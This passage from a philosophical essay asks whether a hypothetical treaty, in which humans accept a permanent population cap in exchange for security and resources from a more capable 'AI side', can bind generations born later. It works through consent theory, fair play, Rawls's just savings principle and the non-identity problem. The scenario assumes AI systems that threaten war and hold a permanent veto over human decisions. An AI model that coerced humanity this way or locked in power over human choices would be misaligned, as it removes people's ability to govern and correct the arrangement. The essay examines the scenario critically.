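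Locke's account of how communities begin makes it hard to claim that even the whole signing generation consented. He says any number of people may form a community, because those who stay out remain as free as before, and that the majority then decides for its members. But the limit counts every living human, including those who wanted no part in it. If 60% of adults voted for the model agreement in 2030, the other 40% would not have consented, because there is no political society of all humans in which a majority could decide for them.

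Madison relied on tacit assent as the alternative to Jefferson's expiring laws. He argued that, in strict theory, majority rule itself needs everybody's assent. Without tacit assent, a society would have to re-enact all its laws unanimously whenever someone came of age, or get each newcomer's express agreement to majority rule. So Madison inferred assent "where no positive dissent appears". Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, similarly reads Locke as treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. This version of tacit consent seems right for people who never think about the limit. But a couple who are refused a permit and protest have rebutted the presumption. If a majority of humans voted against the limit in 2090, they would have rebutted it for humanity as a whole, yet the limit would still be in force.

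David Hume made the best-known attack on tacit consent in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), before Madison's letter. He argues that living in a country implies consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying when he could leave only by jumping into the ocean. Hume also imagines a usurper whose disciplined troops keep a country quiet for a decade or so. If the rightful prince then returns, the people's quiet under him is no better evidence of consent than their quiet under the usurper. Humans would likewise go on living under the population limit whether the AI side was generous or brutal, so their living under it is no evidence that they accept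 it.

A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, accepts that people can consent by keeping silent, provided that they do it deliberately. The teaching handout *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* summarises an example from his 1976 paper. A company chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. The board has consented, because everyone knew that silence would count as consent, had time to speak and could object easily and without serious consequences. If the only way to object were to cut off one's arm at the elbow, silence would not be consent. Under the model agreement, nobody asks for objections, and an objection by humanity as a whole might lead to war.

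Suppose the parties tried to meet Simmons's conditions by sending everyone who turned 21 a form with a box for refusing the limit and no penalty for ticking it. The limit applies to the total population, however. If 1% of a population at its limit of 10 billion refused, that would be 100 million people. If all their descendants also refused, and their numbers grew by 1% a year while everyone else made room for them, they would reach 10 billion in about 460 years. Those who had accepted the limit would foresee this and have good reason to withdraw. It is hard to see how an agreement could both leave each person free to refuse and guarantee a fixed total.

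### What leaving would mean

Stephen Puryear's *Consent by Residence* (2019) defends the view that people consent to a country's laws by living there. Puryear argues that people can consent without meaning to. At a port in Barbados, a sign told him that entering the terminal counted as consent to a search. He went in only to reach the town, but he thinks he consented anyway. He also argues that people can consent without knowing it, if they ought to have known. Educated adults realise that they submit to the local law when they travel abroad, so he thinks they should realise that they also submit to the law at home by staying there.

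Puryear answers Hume's objection by arguing that staying can be voluntary even when leaving is impossible. He borrows an example from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and gladly stays. Puryear guesses that fewer than 10% of people in the United States would rather leave but cannot, and he concludes that most residents of liberal democracies stay voluntarily and so consent.

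Puryear's argument works much less well for a rule that covers every human. His point about knowledge starts from travellers, who understand what they are doing when they cross a border into a place with different laws. Nobody enters the limit from outside, so nobody has that experience to draw on. His point about wanting to stay also changes when there is nowhere else to go. Puryear asks only whether people stay willingly, not whether they like their government. But the man in the locked room can want his friend's company without accepting the rules set by the person with the key. In the same way, a woman in 2090 may be glad to be alive on Earth and still hate the limit. If her gladness counted as consent, anyone who enjoyed life would have consented to any rule that covered everyone, however bad.

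Puryear himself does not count people who act under duress as consenting. He borrows an example from Michael Otsuka, in which someone climbs a tree to escape a flood. Puryear thinks her choice is not voluntary enough to count as consent, because she makes it only to avoid something worse. Humans who kept to the limit only because they feared war would be in the same position.

It is hard to say how a person could leave the agreement. Moving to another country wouldn't help, because the limit counts humans wherever they live. It would also count a colonist on Mars, where the resources would belong to the AI side, apart from any within the human 0.01%. A person can't give up the agreement's protection in exchange for the freedom to have children, because whatever protects her neighbours protects her too. If it were ever possible to move a mind into a machine, she might escape the count by ceasing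 to be a living human, but that is closer to Hume's jump into the ocean than to emigration.

Some consent theorists, including Harry Beran and Michael Walzer, accept that existing states would need reform before they could claim their residents' consent. Following this reasoning, the parties could reserve a region, with its own resources, for people who rejected the limit. But if the region's population could grow without limit, it would become what the AI side wanted the agreement to prevent, a large human population with too little and a motive to demand more. If the region had its own limit, the people who moved there would still be living under one.

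### Taking the benefits

Simmons thinks Locke mistook another source of duty for consent. Someone who joins a baseball game has not agreed to obey the umpire, but she may still have to accept his decisions, because it would be unfair to take part and ignore them. If enjoying roads and police protection obliges people to obey the law, Simmons says, the obligation comes from fairness or gratitude.

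In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fairness, which gives people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*). John Rawls adopted the principle but later applied it only to people who had willingly accepted the benefits of a just arrangement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, he concluded that most citizens of a reasonably just society have no general obligation to obey its laws, but that they do have a natural duty to support just institutions, regardless of their voluntary acts.

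Robert Nozick objects to Hart with an example about a public address system. Some neighbours install one and assign each of the area's 365 people a day to play records, read news and tell amusing stories on it. You sometimes open your window and enjoy listening, and then your turn comes. Nozick thinks you need not give up the day, because people cannot place you under an obligation by giving you something you never asked for. The couple in 2090 never asked for security from AI either, and unlike you, they could not choose whether to receive the benefit.

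The political theorist George Klosko replies that some goods are so important that acceptance is unnecessary. Whatever else people want, they need national defence and public order for an acceptable life, so we may presume that they want these goods. If the benefits of such a good outweigh the burdens, and everyone shares both fairly, those who receive it must do their part whether or not they accepted it. The handout *Two fair-play theories of political obligation* contrasts this version of fair play with the voluntary one, which requires acceptance. *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* points out that people cannot "accept" goods such as defence or public health in the usual sense, so a principle that requires acceptance is of little help in understanding duties to the state.

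Security from far more capable AI seems as indispensable as national defence, provided that the danger is real. But under Klosko's principle, the duty is owed to the people who have carried the burden, and most of the signers will have carried little of it. It will have fallen on people who went without a child in the decades before 2090 to keep the total within the limit. If the couple have a child without a permit, they benefit from the others' restraint while refusing to share it. Those others have a real complaint, and I don't see that it depends on anyone having consented. But the AI side could share that complaint only if it too had given up something it was entitled to do.

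The strength of the complaint depends on how people share the burden. Once the population has reached the limit, an equal share is about two children per couple, and the burden falls on people who want more. But if lifespans jumped to, say, 1,000 years, people who came of age just after the jump might wait centuries for a permit when older people had already had their children, and no way of dividing permits among the younger people could make that fair.

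The value of security does not show that the terms are fair either. Suppose that one company owns the only well in a desert town and supplies water on condition that no family has a third child. The families would be sensible to accept rather than die of thirst, but they could still ask what the condition has to do with supplying water. Later humans could ask the AI side the same about the population limit, since a promise never to demand more than 0.01% might protect the division of resources just as well. People accept harsher terms for things they need more, so their willingness to accept is poor evidence that the terms are fair.

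Another objection is that people who receive such benefits owe something in return but may choose how to repay it. Later generations might prefer to give back part of their 0.01%, or to help the AI side in some way that nobody in 2030 could have predicted. The model agreement allows only one form of repayment. Klosko's best answer is that a protective scheme often needs one particular contribution, as an army needs soldiers. It is doubtful that the AI side needs fewer humans in that sense.

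The philosopher Laura Valentini, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that consent, unlike fair play, can give someone a reason to obey a law because it is the law, whatever it requires. If the couple had really consented to the limit, they would have a reason to keep to it even if the number was badly chosen. If their duty comes only from fair play, it lasts only while this limit provides security without an unreasonable burden.

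### What they would have agreed to

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the kind of reasoning that would bind the couple because they would have said yes if asked. In *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on Rawls, he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, and he learns its value on Tuesday. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday. Simmons makes the related point that "would have consented" describes a person's state of mind, whereas consent is an act that changes what people may do to each other.

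Defenders of imagined contracts can reply with another example from the same essay. Two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the pack is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other has good cards and wants to play on. The first says they would both have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand. He means that his solution is so plainly fair that only someone about to win would reject it, not that they have a contract. Imagining an agreement can reveal a reason in this way, and Rawls's original position applies a more elaborate version of the method to whole societies.

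One could ask what people would have accepted in 2030 if they had not known whether they would be signers or a couple refused a permit in 2090. They would probably have preferred some limit to a war that humans would lose, but they would also have wanted a way to revise it once the danger had passed. If the AI side refused to allow revision, they might have accepted the model agreement as it stands. But then their imagined consent would show only that signing was better than fighting. It would show the same for a limit of one billion, or for almost any terms that left them alive, so it does little to justify these particular terms.

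Imagined consent is most persuasive when nobody can ask the person concerned. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she would presumably agree, but he has to ask her once she wakes up. The signers in 2030 cannot consult people who do not exist yet, so they may have to act on a guess about what those people would want. By 2090 those people can answer for themselves, so there is no longer any reason to rely on the guess.

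The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought that Locke's theory rested on an imagined contract. On her reading, people owe obedience to a government because it keeps to the terms its founders would have had to set, and their personal consent hardly matters. Simmons disagrees, and gives the example of a man who promises a friend both to help him commit a murder and to give him half his income for a year. The first promise does not bind him because murder is wrong. The second does, but he owes the money because he promised it, not because giving money away is permissible. If Simmons is right, showing that the population limit is fair removes an objection to it but does not show that people born later promised to keep it.

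### Signing on behalf of the unborn

Parents often agree to things for their children, such as schools, vaccinations and which country to live in, and the children cannot undo most of these choices later. Locke thought this authority ended when the child grew up, and Joel Feinberg, in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), argued that parents must keep certain choices open until the child is old enough to make them. Whether to have children is plausibly one of those choices.

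A parent may agree to the amputation of a child's leg to save her life. The signers might say they did the same for their descendants, giving up one important freedom so that those descendants could live at all. This is probably the best case for consent by proxy, and it would justify a lot if war was the only alternative. But it doesn't justify making the limit permanent. An amputation is permanent because no surgeon can put the leg back, whereas later humans could easily lift a population limit if the signers had not agreed to give the AI side a veto. A parent who chose an irreversible operation when a reversible one was available would need some further reason.

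The signers are also poor guardians, because they stand to gain from a bargain that mostly burdens their wards. Trust law deals with this kind of conflict. Under the Variation of Trusts Act 1958, English courts can approve changes to a trust on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, but generally only if the change benefits them. However, the court's authority is over property placed in trust, a gift that the beneficiaries are free to refuse. It cannot promise on their behalf that they will never have more than two children.

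An official who spoke only for future people would avoid the signers' conflict of interest. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews how public bodies take account of the long term and makes recommendations to them. In negotiations with the AI side, a similar official could press for a review every fifty years, or refuse to support a clause that protected the signers at their descendants' expense. This would probably produce a better agreement.

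The official may not be able to supply authority as well, because people who do not yet exist cannot appoint or dismiss anyone. Jeremy Bentham mocked this sort of representation when a judge named Ashhurst said that the English lived only under laws to which they had given their "virtual consent". In a passage that Simmons reprints, Bentham imagines a ruler of Morocco who tells his people that they too have consented, because their virtual representative makes all the laws, "and I am he". A conscientious official would be far better than this ruler, but she too would get her right to speak from someone other than the people she claims to represent.

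Could later generations ratify a limit agreed before they were born? The law of agency allows people to ratify a contract that someone made in their name without permission, but the person or company ratifying it must have existed when it was made. In *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), some men ordered wine for a hotel company that they were about to form. The company was formed, but it failed after the wine had been drunk. An English court held that the company could not ratify a contract older than itself, so the men who signed had to pay. A new company could have made a fresh contract on the same terms. People in 2090 could do the same with the limit, but the agreement would count as theirs only if they were able to turn it down.

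### Fair terms and binding terms

Simmons's *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) explains why imagined consent and honest representation can help justify an arrangement without creating an obligation. In his sense, an arrangement is justified if it is morally acceptable and more advantageous than the alternatives. Legitimacy is a right over particular people, and it depends on what has actually happened between them and whoever claims the right. He draws the contrast partly from Nozick, who thought that a minimal state, one that only protects people, could be justified. If somebody imposed such a state on a people entirely by force, it might be a good kind of state and still have no more right to rule them than a group of its own subjects would have.

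On this distinction, showing that later people would have accepted the limit, or that a loyal official had bargained for them, helps show only whether the signers treated them fairly. That matters a great deal to a couple in 2090 who suspect their grandparents betrayed them. Tacit consent would create an obligation if people gave it, but under the model agreement hardly anyone could. Fair play can also create an obligation, and it is the only substitute that seems likely to apply to many people born under the limit.

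Many philosophers would not separate a state's justification so sharply from its legitimacy. Simmons says that the dominant approach today, which he calls Kantian, uses the same arguments for both. Hume had gone further and denied that allegiance needs a promise. He argued that people must obey government because society could not otherwise survive, and that they must keep promises for much the same reason, so he saw no point in deriving one duty from the other. His reasoning also counters Jefferson's example of a generation whose members all come of age on the same day. Hume allowed that if humans succeeded one another all at once, like silkworms and butterflies, each generation might choose its own government. But because people die and are born every hour, he thought newcomers have to conform to the constitution they find.

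A follower of Hume could therefore tell the couple that they must keep to the limit, whether or not they consented, because humanity cannot survive without it. Like any appeal to survival, this argument no longer applies once the danger has passed. Hume's argument about overlapping lives also does not support a rule that humans could never change by themselves, since he expected every institution to change and objected to violent change.

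Klosko (2004), in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, suggests that principles that fail alone may succeed together, and he combines fair play with a natural duty of justice and a principle of the common good. The combination might bind people whom fair play alone would not, such as those who gain little from the security or who cannot have children anyway. The duty would last only as long as the limit did some good, because each principle depends on that. During that time, a couple who had a child without a permit could be wronging neighbours who had forgone having one. The AI side could warn the couple of the danger, but it could not accuse them of breaking a promise, since they had never made one.

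## Would a fair rule between generations allow the limit?

The signers could have treated the couple in 2090 unfairly without breaking any promise to them, just as a father can wrong his daughter by spending money her grandmother left for her. They could also have treated the couple fairly without asking them. Deciding which they did requires a rule about what a generation may take and what it must leave. The best-known attempt at such a rule is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls was writing about how much wealth to save, so his theory has to be extended somewhat to cover a population limit.

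### The just savings principle

Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it, which generation they belong to, or whether their society is poor or rich. He calls this the original position. The people in it ask how much they would be willing to save at each stage of development, assuming every other generation saves at the same rates. Their answer is the just savings principle, which sets what each generation must preserve and pass on.

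Rawls gives no figures, because he thinks nobody can yet fix the rates precisely. But he says that each generation must preserve the gains of culture and civilisation, keep just institutions intact and put aside some capital, which for him includes knowledge and skills as well as factories. A poor society should save at a low rate and a richer one at a higher rate, since saving is then less of a burden. Once just institutions are secure, net saving can fall to zero, and a society only has to maintain what it has. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, calls these stages the accumulation phase and the steady-state phase.

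Rawls wanted to avoid asking too much of early generations. Economists who simply add up well-being over time can ask a great deal of them, because so many people may live later. In a model by Kenneth Arrow, which Mogensen describes in *The good news about just saving*, the best policy is to save at least two-thirds of output for future people, a burden that Arrow thought unacceptable. The same reasoning could require humans to have no children at all if digital minds would make better use of the resources. Rawls rejects this reasoning because it sets some people's losses against other people's gains.

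Rawls's own method compares neighbouring generations. People ask what they would save for their children and what they would feel entitled to expect from their parents, and they look for a savings rate that seems fair from both positions. If every generation keeps to it, he says, none can complain about any other. The same questions fit the limit quite well. A signer could ask which freedoms she would give up on her grandchildren's behalf, and which she would have let her grandparents give up on hers.

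With saving, early generations give something up and later ones benefit. The Russian writer Alexander Herzen called this a kind of chronological unfairness. Rawls answers that nobody can change the order in which people live: "We can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us." Under the model agreement, the early generation benefits at once and later ones bear the burden. Posterity does something for the signers, because the AI side protects the signers in return for what people born later will give up. The signers accepted those terms, so they cannot attribute the imbalance to nature.

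### From caring about descendants to judging predecessors

Rawls had trouble explaining why people in the original position would save anything. He assumed that they are all contemporaries, although they do not know when they live. If they care only about themselves, they are better off saving nothing, because their choice cannot change whether earlier generations saved. In 1971 he avoided this result by assuming that they represent family lines and care about their descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected that this assumption builds the conclusion into the premises.

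Concern for one's descendants would also do little to protect people from the limit. Someone whose daughter was five in 2030 could expect her to be 36 when the limit began to restrict births in 2061, and to have had a family by then if she wanted one. The burden would fall mostly on grandchildren and later generations, about whom people care less. It is also unclear who could complain. D. Clayton Hubin's *Justice and Future Generations* uses an imagined contract to show how people can have duties of justice regarding future generations without owing them to those generations. If he is right, signers who traded away their grandchildren's freedom might have failed in a duty without wronging the couple in 2090.

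In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls replaced the assumption about family lines. People in the original position again care only about their own share, but they must choose a savings rule they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Since they do not know which generation they belong to, the rule applies to all. Pontin, in *The Role of ‘Previous Generations’ in the Just Savings Principle*, considers this an improvement because previous generations are more tangible than future ones.

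Picchio points out that, under the new version, anyone who might belong to the first generation to save still has some reason to refuse. In his illustration, every generation has an income of 2 if nobody saves. If everyone saves, the first generation gets 1, the second 3 and all later ones 5. Picchio thinks people who might belong to the first generation should take the gamble, because the possible loss is small and the possible gain is large.

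A population limit reverses this pattern. The signers come first and are likely to do best, so someone who did not know which generation she would belong to would worry about being born later. Under the revised test, the question is whether the people who live under the limit would want the signers to have accepted it. That fits the model agreement better than the original test.

### What the original position cannot choose

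In a letter to the economist Edmund Phelps, Rawls doubted that his theory could determine an optimum population. He had meant it to apply to savings, "taking population size as more or less given". Meijers quotes the letter in *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers* (2017) and offers a possible reason from another economist, John Roemer. Any number of people can share resources justly, so if two worlds of different sizes both do so, neither is more just than the other. Meijers agrees that there is no optimum, but in *Justice in procreation* (2016) he argues that the size of future generations must at least be compatible with sustainable just institutions. Presumably either one billion or ten billion people could have such institutions, so this condition does little to support one limit over another.

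Rawls's test also runs into trouble when the chosen rule affects who exists. If people in the early nineteenth century had permanently fixed the population at its level then, about a billion, hardly anyone now living would have been born. Today's people would be glad that nobody did so, but they might equally be glad of every war and famine that brought their great-grandparents together. Mogensen finds it absurd to conclude that past generations acted justly, whatever they did, because their descendants owe their existence to it. He also thinks we cannot coherently imagine an assembly choosing among options if some of them would mean that some of its members had never existed.

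Mogensen's solution is to change how people in the original position think about their choice. Causal decision theory, which Rawls seems to assume, recommends the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that one would be happiest to learn one had chosen. On the evidential view, someone who picks a generous savings rate gets good news, since earlier generations were reasoning in the same way and presumably saved generously for her. She learns nothing about whether she exists, because she already knows that she does. Applied to the limit, this means that people take their own existence as given and ask under what terms they would like to live. They do not consider those whom the limit prevents from being born.

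David Heyd goes further in *A Value or an Obligation?* (2009). He argues that a theory of fair shares between generations depends on how many future people there will be and who they are, and that a contract behind a veil of ignorance cannot settle either. This seems right about the number itself, so nobody can use Rawls's contract to show that a limit of 10 billion is fairer than one of 9 or 20 billion. But the couple in 2090 can complain instead about the permits, the AI side's veto, or bearing a burden for other people's safety, because Heyd's argument leaves room for complaints about how actual people share benefits and burdens.

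Rawls later argued, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), that a people, acting through its government, must take responsibility for its territory and the size of its population, because an asset tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent bears the loss for neglecting it. He thinks a people that outgrows its land may not conquer more or move into another people's territory without its consent. Meijers illustrates the idea with two countries named by the philosopher David Miller, Condominium and Procreatia. They start out equally rich, but Procreatia's population keeps growing, and after some decades it is much poorer. Rawls thinks Condominium owes Procreatia no transfer of wealth to reduce the gap.

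By this reasoning, humans could keep control of their numbers and accept that the 0.01% would never grow. The AI side could reply that the argument will fail once Procreatia's grandchildren are hungry. Meijers says it is hard to hold people responsible for what their ancestors did before they were born, and he thinks poor descendants could still have a claim to help. If people in 2400 would have such a claim, the AI side has some reason to ask for the limit now. But the duty Meijers has in mind is to help a society establish just institutions, which might require very little of the AI side.

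### What the signers were trying to avoid

Whether people born later would want the signers to have accepted the limit depends on what would have happened otherwise. If refusing would have led to human extinction, someone who did not know which generation she belonged to would want them to have accepted, since she could then be one of the many people living safely under the limit instead of one of the last humans.

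Even this conclusion depends on how people in the original position reason. Mogensen discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson about a rule that tells each generation to use up everything and leave no descendants. If people thought that choosing this rule would cause it to be followed, they could infer that they were the first generation, and they would choose it because they would live better. Similarly, a generation that cared only about itself might keep all its freedoms and let humanity end after its death. But if the choice is only evidence of which rule is followed, nobody can infer in advance that she belongs to the first generation. She might well prefer to learn that there are many generations, most of them richer than the first.

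Extinction is also the kind of outcome for which Rawls recommends maximin, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Picchio lists Rawls's three conditions for using it: nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is little to gain above what maximin guarantees, and some other option could lead to a result that one can hardly accept. But people who reasoned only this way would accept the limit to remove even a tiny chance of extinction. In practice, the signers would have to judge how great the danger was, and they would be tempted to exaggerate it because other people would bear most of the burden of avoiding it.

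Even a real danger of extinction would not justify every term of the model agreement. Rawls's just savings principle sets a different rate for each stage of development, and saving can stop once it has achieved its purpose. A fair rule about population size would presumably work the same way, with a strict limit while the danger was great and a looser one, or none, as it passed. The signers could defend a permanent limit only if the AI side would accept nothing else. They could then cite Rawls's remark that an injustice is tolerable only when it is necessary to avoid a greater one. The AI side could not use that defence if it had made the threat.

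Now suppose the AI side offered humans 0.01% of the accessible universe's resources with a population limit, or 0.001% without one. Among 10 billion people, the smaller share would still meet Bostrom and Shulman's minimum of a quadrillionth each. Rawls asks for no more than just institutions need, and he thinks that beyond some point wealth becomes "a meaningless distraction at best if not a temptation to indulgence". So people in the original position would have little to gain from the larger share, and they could lose a lot if they turned out to want a child and could not have one. They would probably choose the smaller share. If their descendants multiplied until each person's share became very small, they would have to limit their own numbers, but they could decide when and how.

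The answer would change if the smaller share were too small to support just institutions, because people who had to choose between a limit and permanent destitution might reasonably choose the limit. At 0.001% of a universe's resources, the share is very unlikely to be that small, but it could be if "available resources" meant only those of the Earth.

Finally, suppose the agreement mostly benefited the signers. The AI side might have been dangerous for only about thirty years, until each side could inspect the other, or it might have offered long lives only to the signers. If the adults of 1930 had made such a bargain, they might have secured thirty years of peace by promising that from 1961 the world's population would never exceed three billion, roughly its actual size that year. Most of the signers of 2030 would have grown up under that limit, long after the danger had passed, and would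 think their grandparents had cheated them. They would therefore fail Rawls's revised test if they signed a similar agreement themselves.

Motives would probably be mixed, and people born later would have trouble telling what the signers had feared. One clue would be whether the signers had accepted any burden themselves. Freezing the population on the day of signing would have been too abrupt, but they could have taken less of the wealth and left more to their successors, or given up some benefit in return for a right of review. In Rawls's theory of justice, each generation passes on a fair equivalent of what it received. Signers who left their successors nothing but the limit would be hard to defend by that standard, even if their fear had been justified.

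### Is having children a basic liberty?

Rawls ranks his principles in this order: equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, the just savings principle, and the difference principle, which allows inequalities if they benefit the least advantaged. A generation may therefore have to live more modestly for its successors' sake, but it need not give up its basic liberties for them, and it would be odd if it could sacrifice theirs for its own sake. On the first page of his main text, Rawls denies that a greater good shared by others can make up for some people's loss of freedom, and he later says that liberty may be restricted only for the sake of liberty.

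Whether this protects the couple in 2090 depends on whether having children is a basic liberty. Rawls's list includes political liberty, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, freedom of the person, the right to hold personal property and freedom from arbitrary arrest, but it doesn't mention having children. One could include that under freedom of the person, because few decisions matter more to people and because preventing a birth might require a government to interfere with a woman's body. But every child needs a share of what everyone else lives on, so people could not all exercise an unlimited freedom to have children for ever. Perhaps having a child or two is a basic liberty, while having a fourth is a matter for ordinary law.

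Rawls's few remarks about policy suggest that he would be reluctant to use force. In *The Law of Peoples*, he says that China imposed harsh restrictions on family size and that there is no need to be so harsh, because the simplest, most effective and most acceptable policy is to establish equal justice for women. That policy would help humans stay under the limit wherever women have more children than they want. It would not help if entirely free couples wanted three children, or if people stopped dying at the usual ages. The signers would have promised a fixed limit, so a government that had tried every gentle method would still have to keep to it.

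Picchio draws a parallel with work. Rawls says that the priority of liberty means a society cannot force people into highly productive jobs, even if everyone would then be richer. If humans may not conscript engineers to increase their wealth, they presumably may not forbid a second child to get 0.01% of the universe instead of 0.001%. The case is different if the limit prevents a war that humans would lose. Restricting one liberty would then protect all the others, since people killed in the war would have none.

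The veto raises a separate problem about political liberty. The signers would have had a vote on the population limit, but their successors could vote on it only if the AI side allowed a change. Rawls allows unequal liberty only if it is acceptable to those who have less of it. Later humans might accept the inequality while the veto protected them too, but the signers could not know how long that would be.

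### Who would go without children

Longer lives reduce the number of births that the limit allows each year, but not the number per person. If N people all live for L years, there is room for N/L births a year. Over a lifetime of L years that makes N births, which is one per person or two per couple, whether people live for 80 years or 1,000. Once a population has adjusted to longer lives, they do not by themselves deprive anyone of children.

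The problem arises while the population is adjusting to longer lives. Suppose it has reached the limit of 10 billion, everyone has been living to 80, and a new treatment suddenly lets everyone live to 1,000. The oldest people will not die for another 920 years, and until then the limit allows no births.

| Age to which everyone lives | Births per year at 10 billion | Births per person in a lifetime | Years without births after a sudden rise from 80 |
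|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 125 million | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 million | 1 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 1 | 920 |
| Nobody dies | 0 | 0 | No end |

After 920 years without births, 125 million people would die each year for 80 years, and as many babies could replace them. Births would then stop for another 920 years, because everyone would have been born within the same 80 years. A government could avoid this cycle by allowing only 10 million births a year from the start of the deaths, but the population would then fall to 800 million by the time the last of the original 10 billion died.

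Accidental deaths would still leave room for some births. If people stopped ageing and one in a thousand died each year, births would fall from 125 million to 10 million a year. But with equal numbers at every age up to 80, 3.75 billion people would be under 30 when the treatment arrived, most of them without children yet. At 10 million births a year, it would take 375 years to allow one birth for each of them, even if nobody older or born later had a child.

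The signers would be much better placed than the young people who came after them. If the treatment arrived in 2061, nearly all the signers who wanted children would already have had them. They would keep their places among the 10 billion for centuries, while people in their twenties waited for someone to die before having children. Someone who might turn out to be one of those young people would surely not want the signers to have agreed to the limit without some provision for longer lives.

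A different rule would treat the young much better at a price that Rawls should think worth paying. Instead of limiting the number of living humans, the parties could limit births to one per person in a lifetime. In the example, there would go on being 125 million births a year, and with no deaths for 920 years the population would rise to 125 billion and then stay there. The average share would shrink to 8% of what it would have been at 10 billion. If humans had 0.01% of the accessible universe, that would be 0.8 quadrillionths each, a little under Bostrom and Shulman's suggested minimum but still an enormous fortune. The AI side might object to a population more than twelve times as large, though it would at least know where the growth would end. (If nobody ever died, it would not end, and the population would grow by 125 million a year for ever.)

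A limit on living humans also sets the old against the young, because a couple can have a child only when somebody else dies. People might press the very old to refuse medical treatment, or might ration it. Someone in the original position would have to consider that she might be one of those old people. A lifetime allowance of births avoids this conflict, because couples would not have to wait for someone to die before having a child.

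How governments share out the permits also matters. Rawls wants representatives of the least advantaged in each generation to set the rate of saving, because they have the most to lose if it is too high. They would also have the most to lose if governments sold birth permits to the highest bidder, so they would probably ask for an equal allowance that nobody could buy from them, or at least not cheaply when they were poor.

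### Opportunities and sovereignty

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, thought a contract like Rawls's was a poor basis for justice between generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that people who live at different times cannot cooperate, and that the living have a power over later people that later people never have over them. Daniel Attas, in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle*, agrees that earlier generations gain nothing by cooperating with later ones, but he thinks the original position can be set up as though they did. Barry preferred a rule that needs no contract. In *Circumstances of Justice and Future Generations* (1978), he argued that a generation should not narrow the overall range of opportunities open to its successors, and that if it closes off some, it should create others to compensate.

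The model agreement closes off larger families and a larger humanity, and it opens up whatever people can do with security and great wealth. The signers have obviously widened the range of what later people can do if the alternative was a lost war, but this is much less clear if the alternative was only a smaller share. Barry was thinking of resources like oil. A generation that burns the oil can make up for it by leaving better ways of producing energy, because people want the energy and not the oil. But someone who wants a child does not want something else of equal value instead. Barry's rule might allow the exchange anyway because it concerns only the overall range, which seems to be a weakness in the rule.

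Barry's views on population give the limit some support. Meijers reports that Barry thinks a larger population makes poverty and inequality harder to overcome and total emissions harder to reduce. A limit might therefore preserve opportunities that crowding would destroy. But humans could adopt such a limit for their own reasons and lift it when those reasons no longer applied. The AI side's veto does not strengthen this case, and it takes away the opportunity to reconsider.

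The philosopher Axel Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, distinguishes a generation's jurisdictional sovereignty, roughly its authority to make its own rules, from its effective sovereignty, roughly its real power over how it lives. He defends a range of proposed institutions for protecting future people, arguing that they would share effective sovereignty more fairly between generations while restricting jurisdictional sovereignty only a little. One could defend the population limit in the same way if it saved later humans from subjection, because a conquered people with full authority over its own numbers would have little real power over how it lived. But the signers would have kept their own authority over how many children to have while giving up part of their successors'. *Constitutions and Future Generations* describes a similar trade-off in constitutions, whose rigidity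 protects later people's rights but also takes decisions away from them.

In a later article, *Sovereignty across living generations* (2025), Gosseries disputes the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara's account of whose approval makes a constitution legitimate. On Ferrara's sequential view, roughly, the sovereign is a people that includes its past and future members, and living voters have to respect those members' part in it. On the serial view, which Gosseries defends, each set of living citizens is sovereign in turn. He connects this with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Rawls endorses a similar precept, "what touches all concerns all", but he thinks the original position satisfies it by representing every generation in imagination. The couple in 2090 could ask why they should settle for imaginary representation when they are alive and able to vote.

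That principle does not give humans the only say, however. If the limit prevents the division of resources from being reopened, lifting it could affect the digital minds that use the resources not allotted to humans, so they could claim a say too. But a right to be heard is much weaker than a veto, and the AI side would need a further argument to justify a veto.

Gosseries has also argued that a past generation cannot enforce its rules on people who live entirely after it, which would make the rule of the dead less threatening than Jefferson feared. This would not reassure people living under the model agreement much, because the AI side, which would also have signed it, might still be there to enforce it.

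## Can people who exist because of the limit object to it?

If the signers had refused the limit, the couple in 2090 would almost certainly never have been born. An official could therefore argue that the signing did not leave them worse off, however much the permit rules burden them, because without it they would not exist. If this argument works, it helps the official more than any appeal to old law or tacit consent, because it leaves the couple with no complaint that anyone needs to answer.

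### How the signing decides who is born

"The Non-Identity Problem," a chapter of the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), starts from the fact that everyone grew from one particular egg and one of millions of sperm. If a woman's parents had conceived a month earlier or later, their child would have been someone else, as different from her as a sister. Parfit chooses a month so that nobody will dispute the claim, though he thinks even a few seconds would almost certainly have meant a different sperm.

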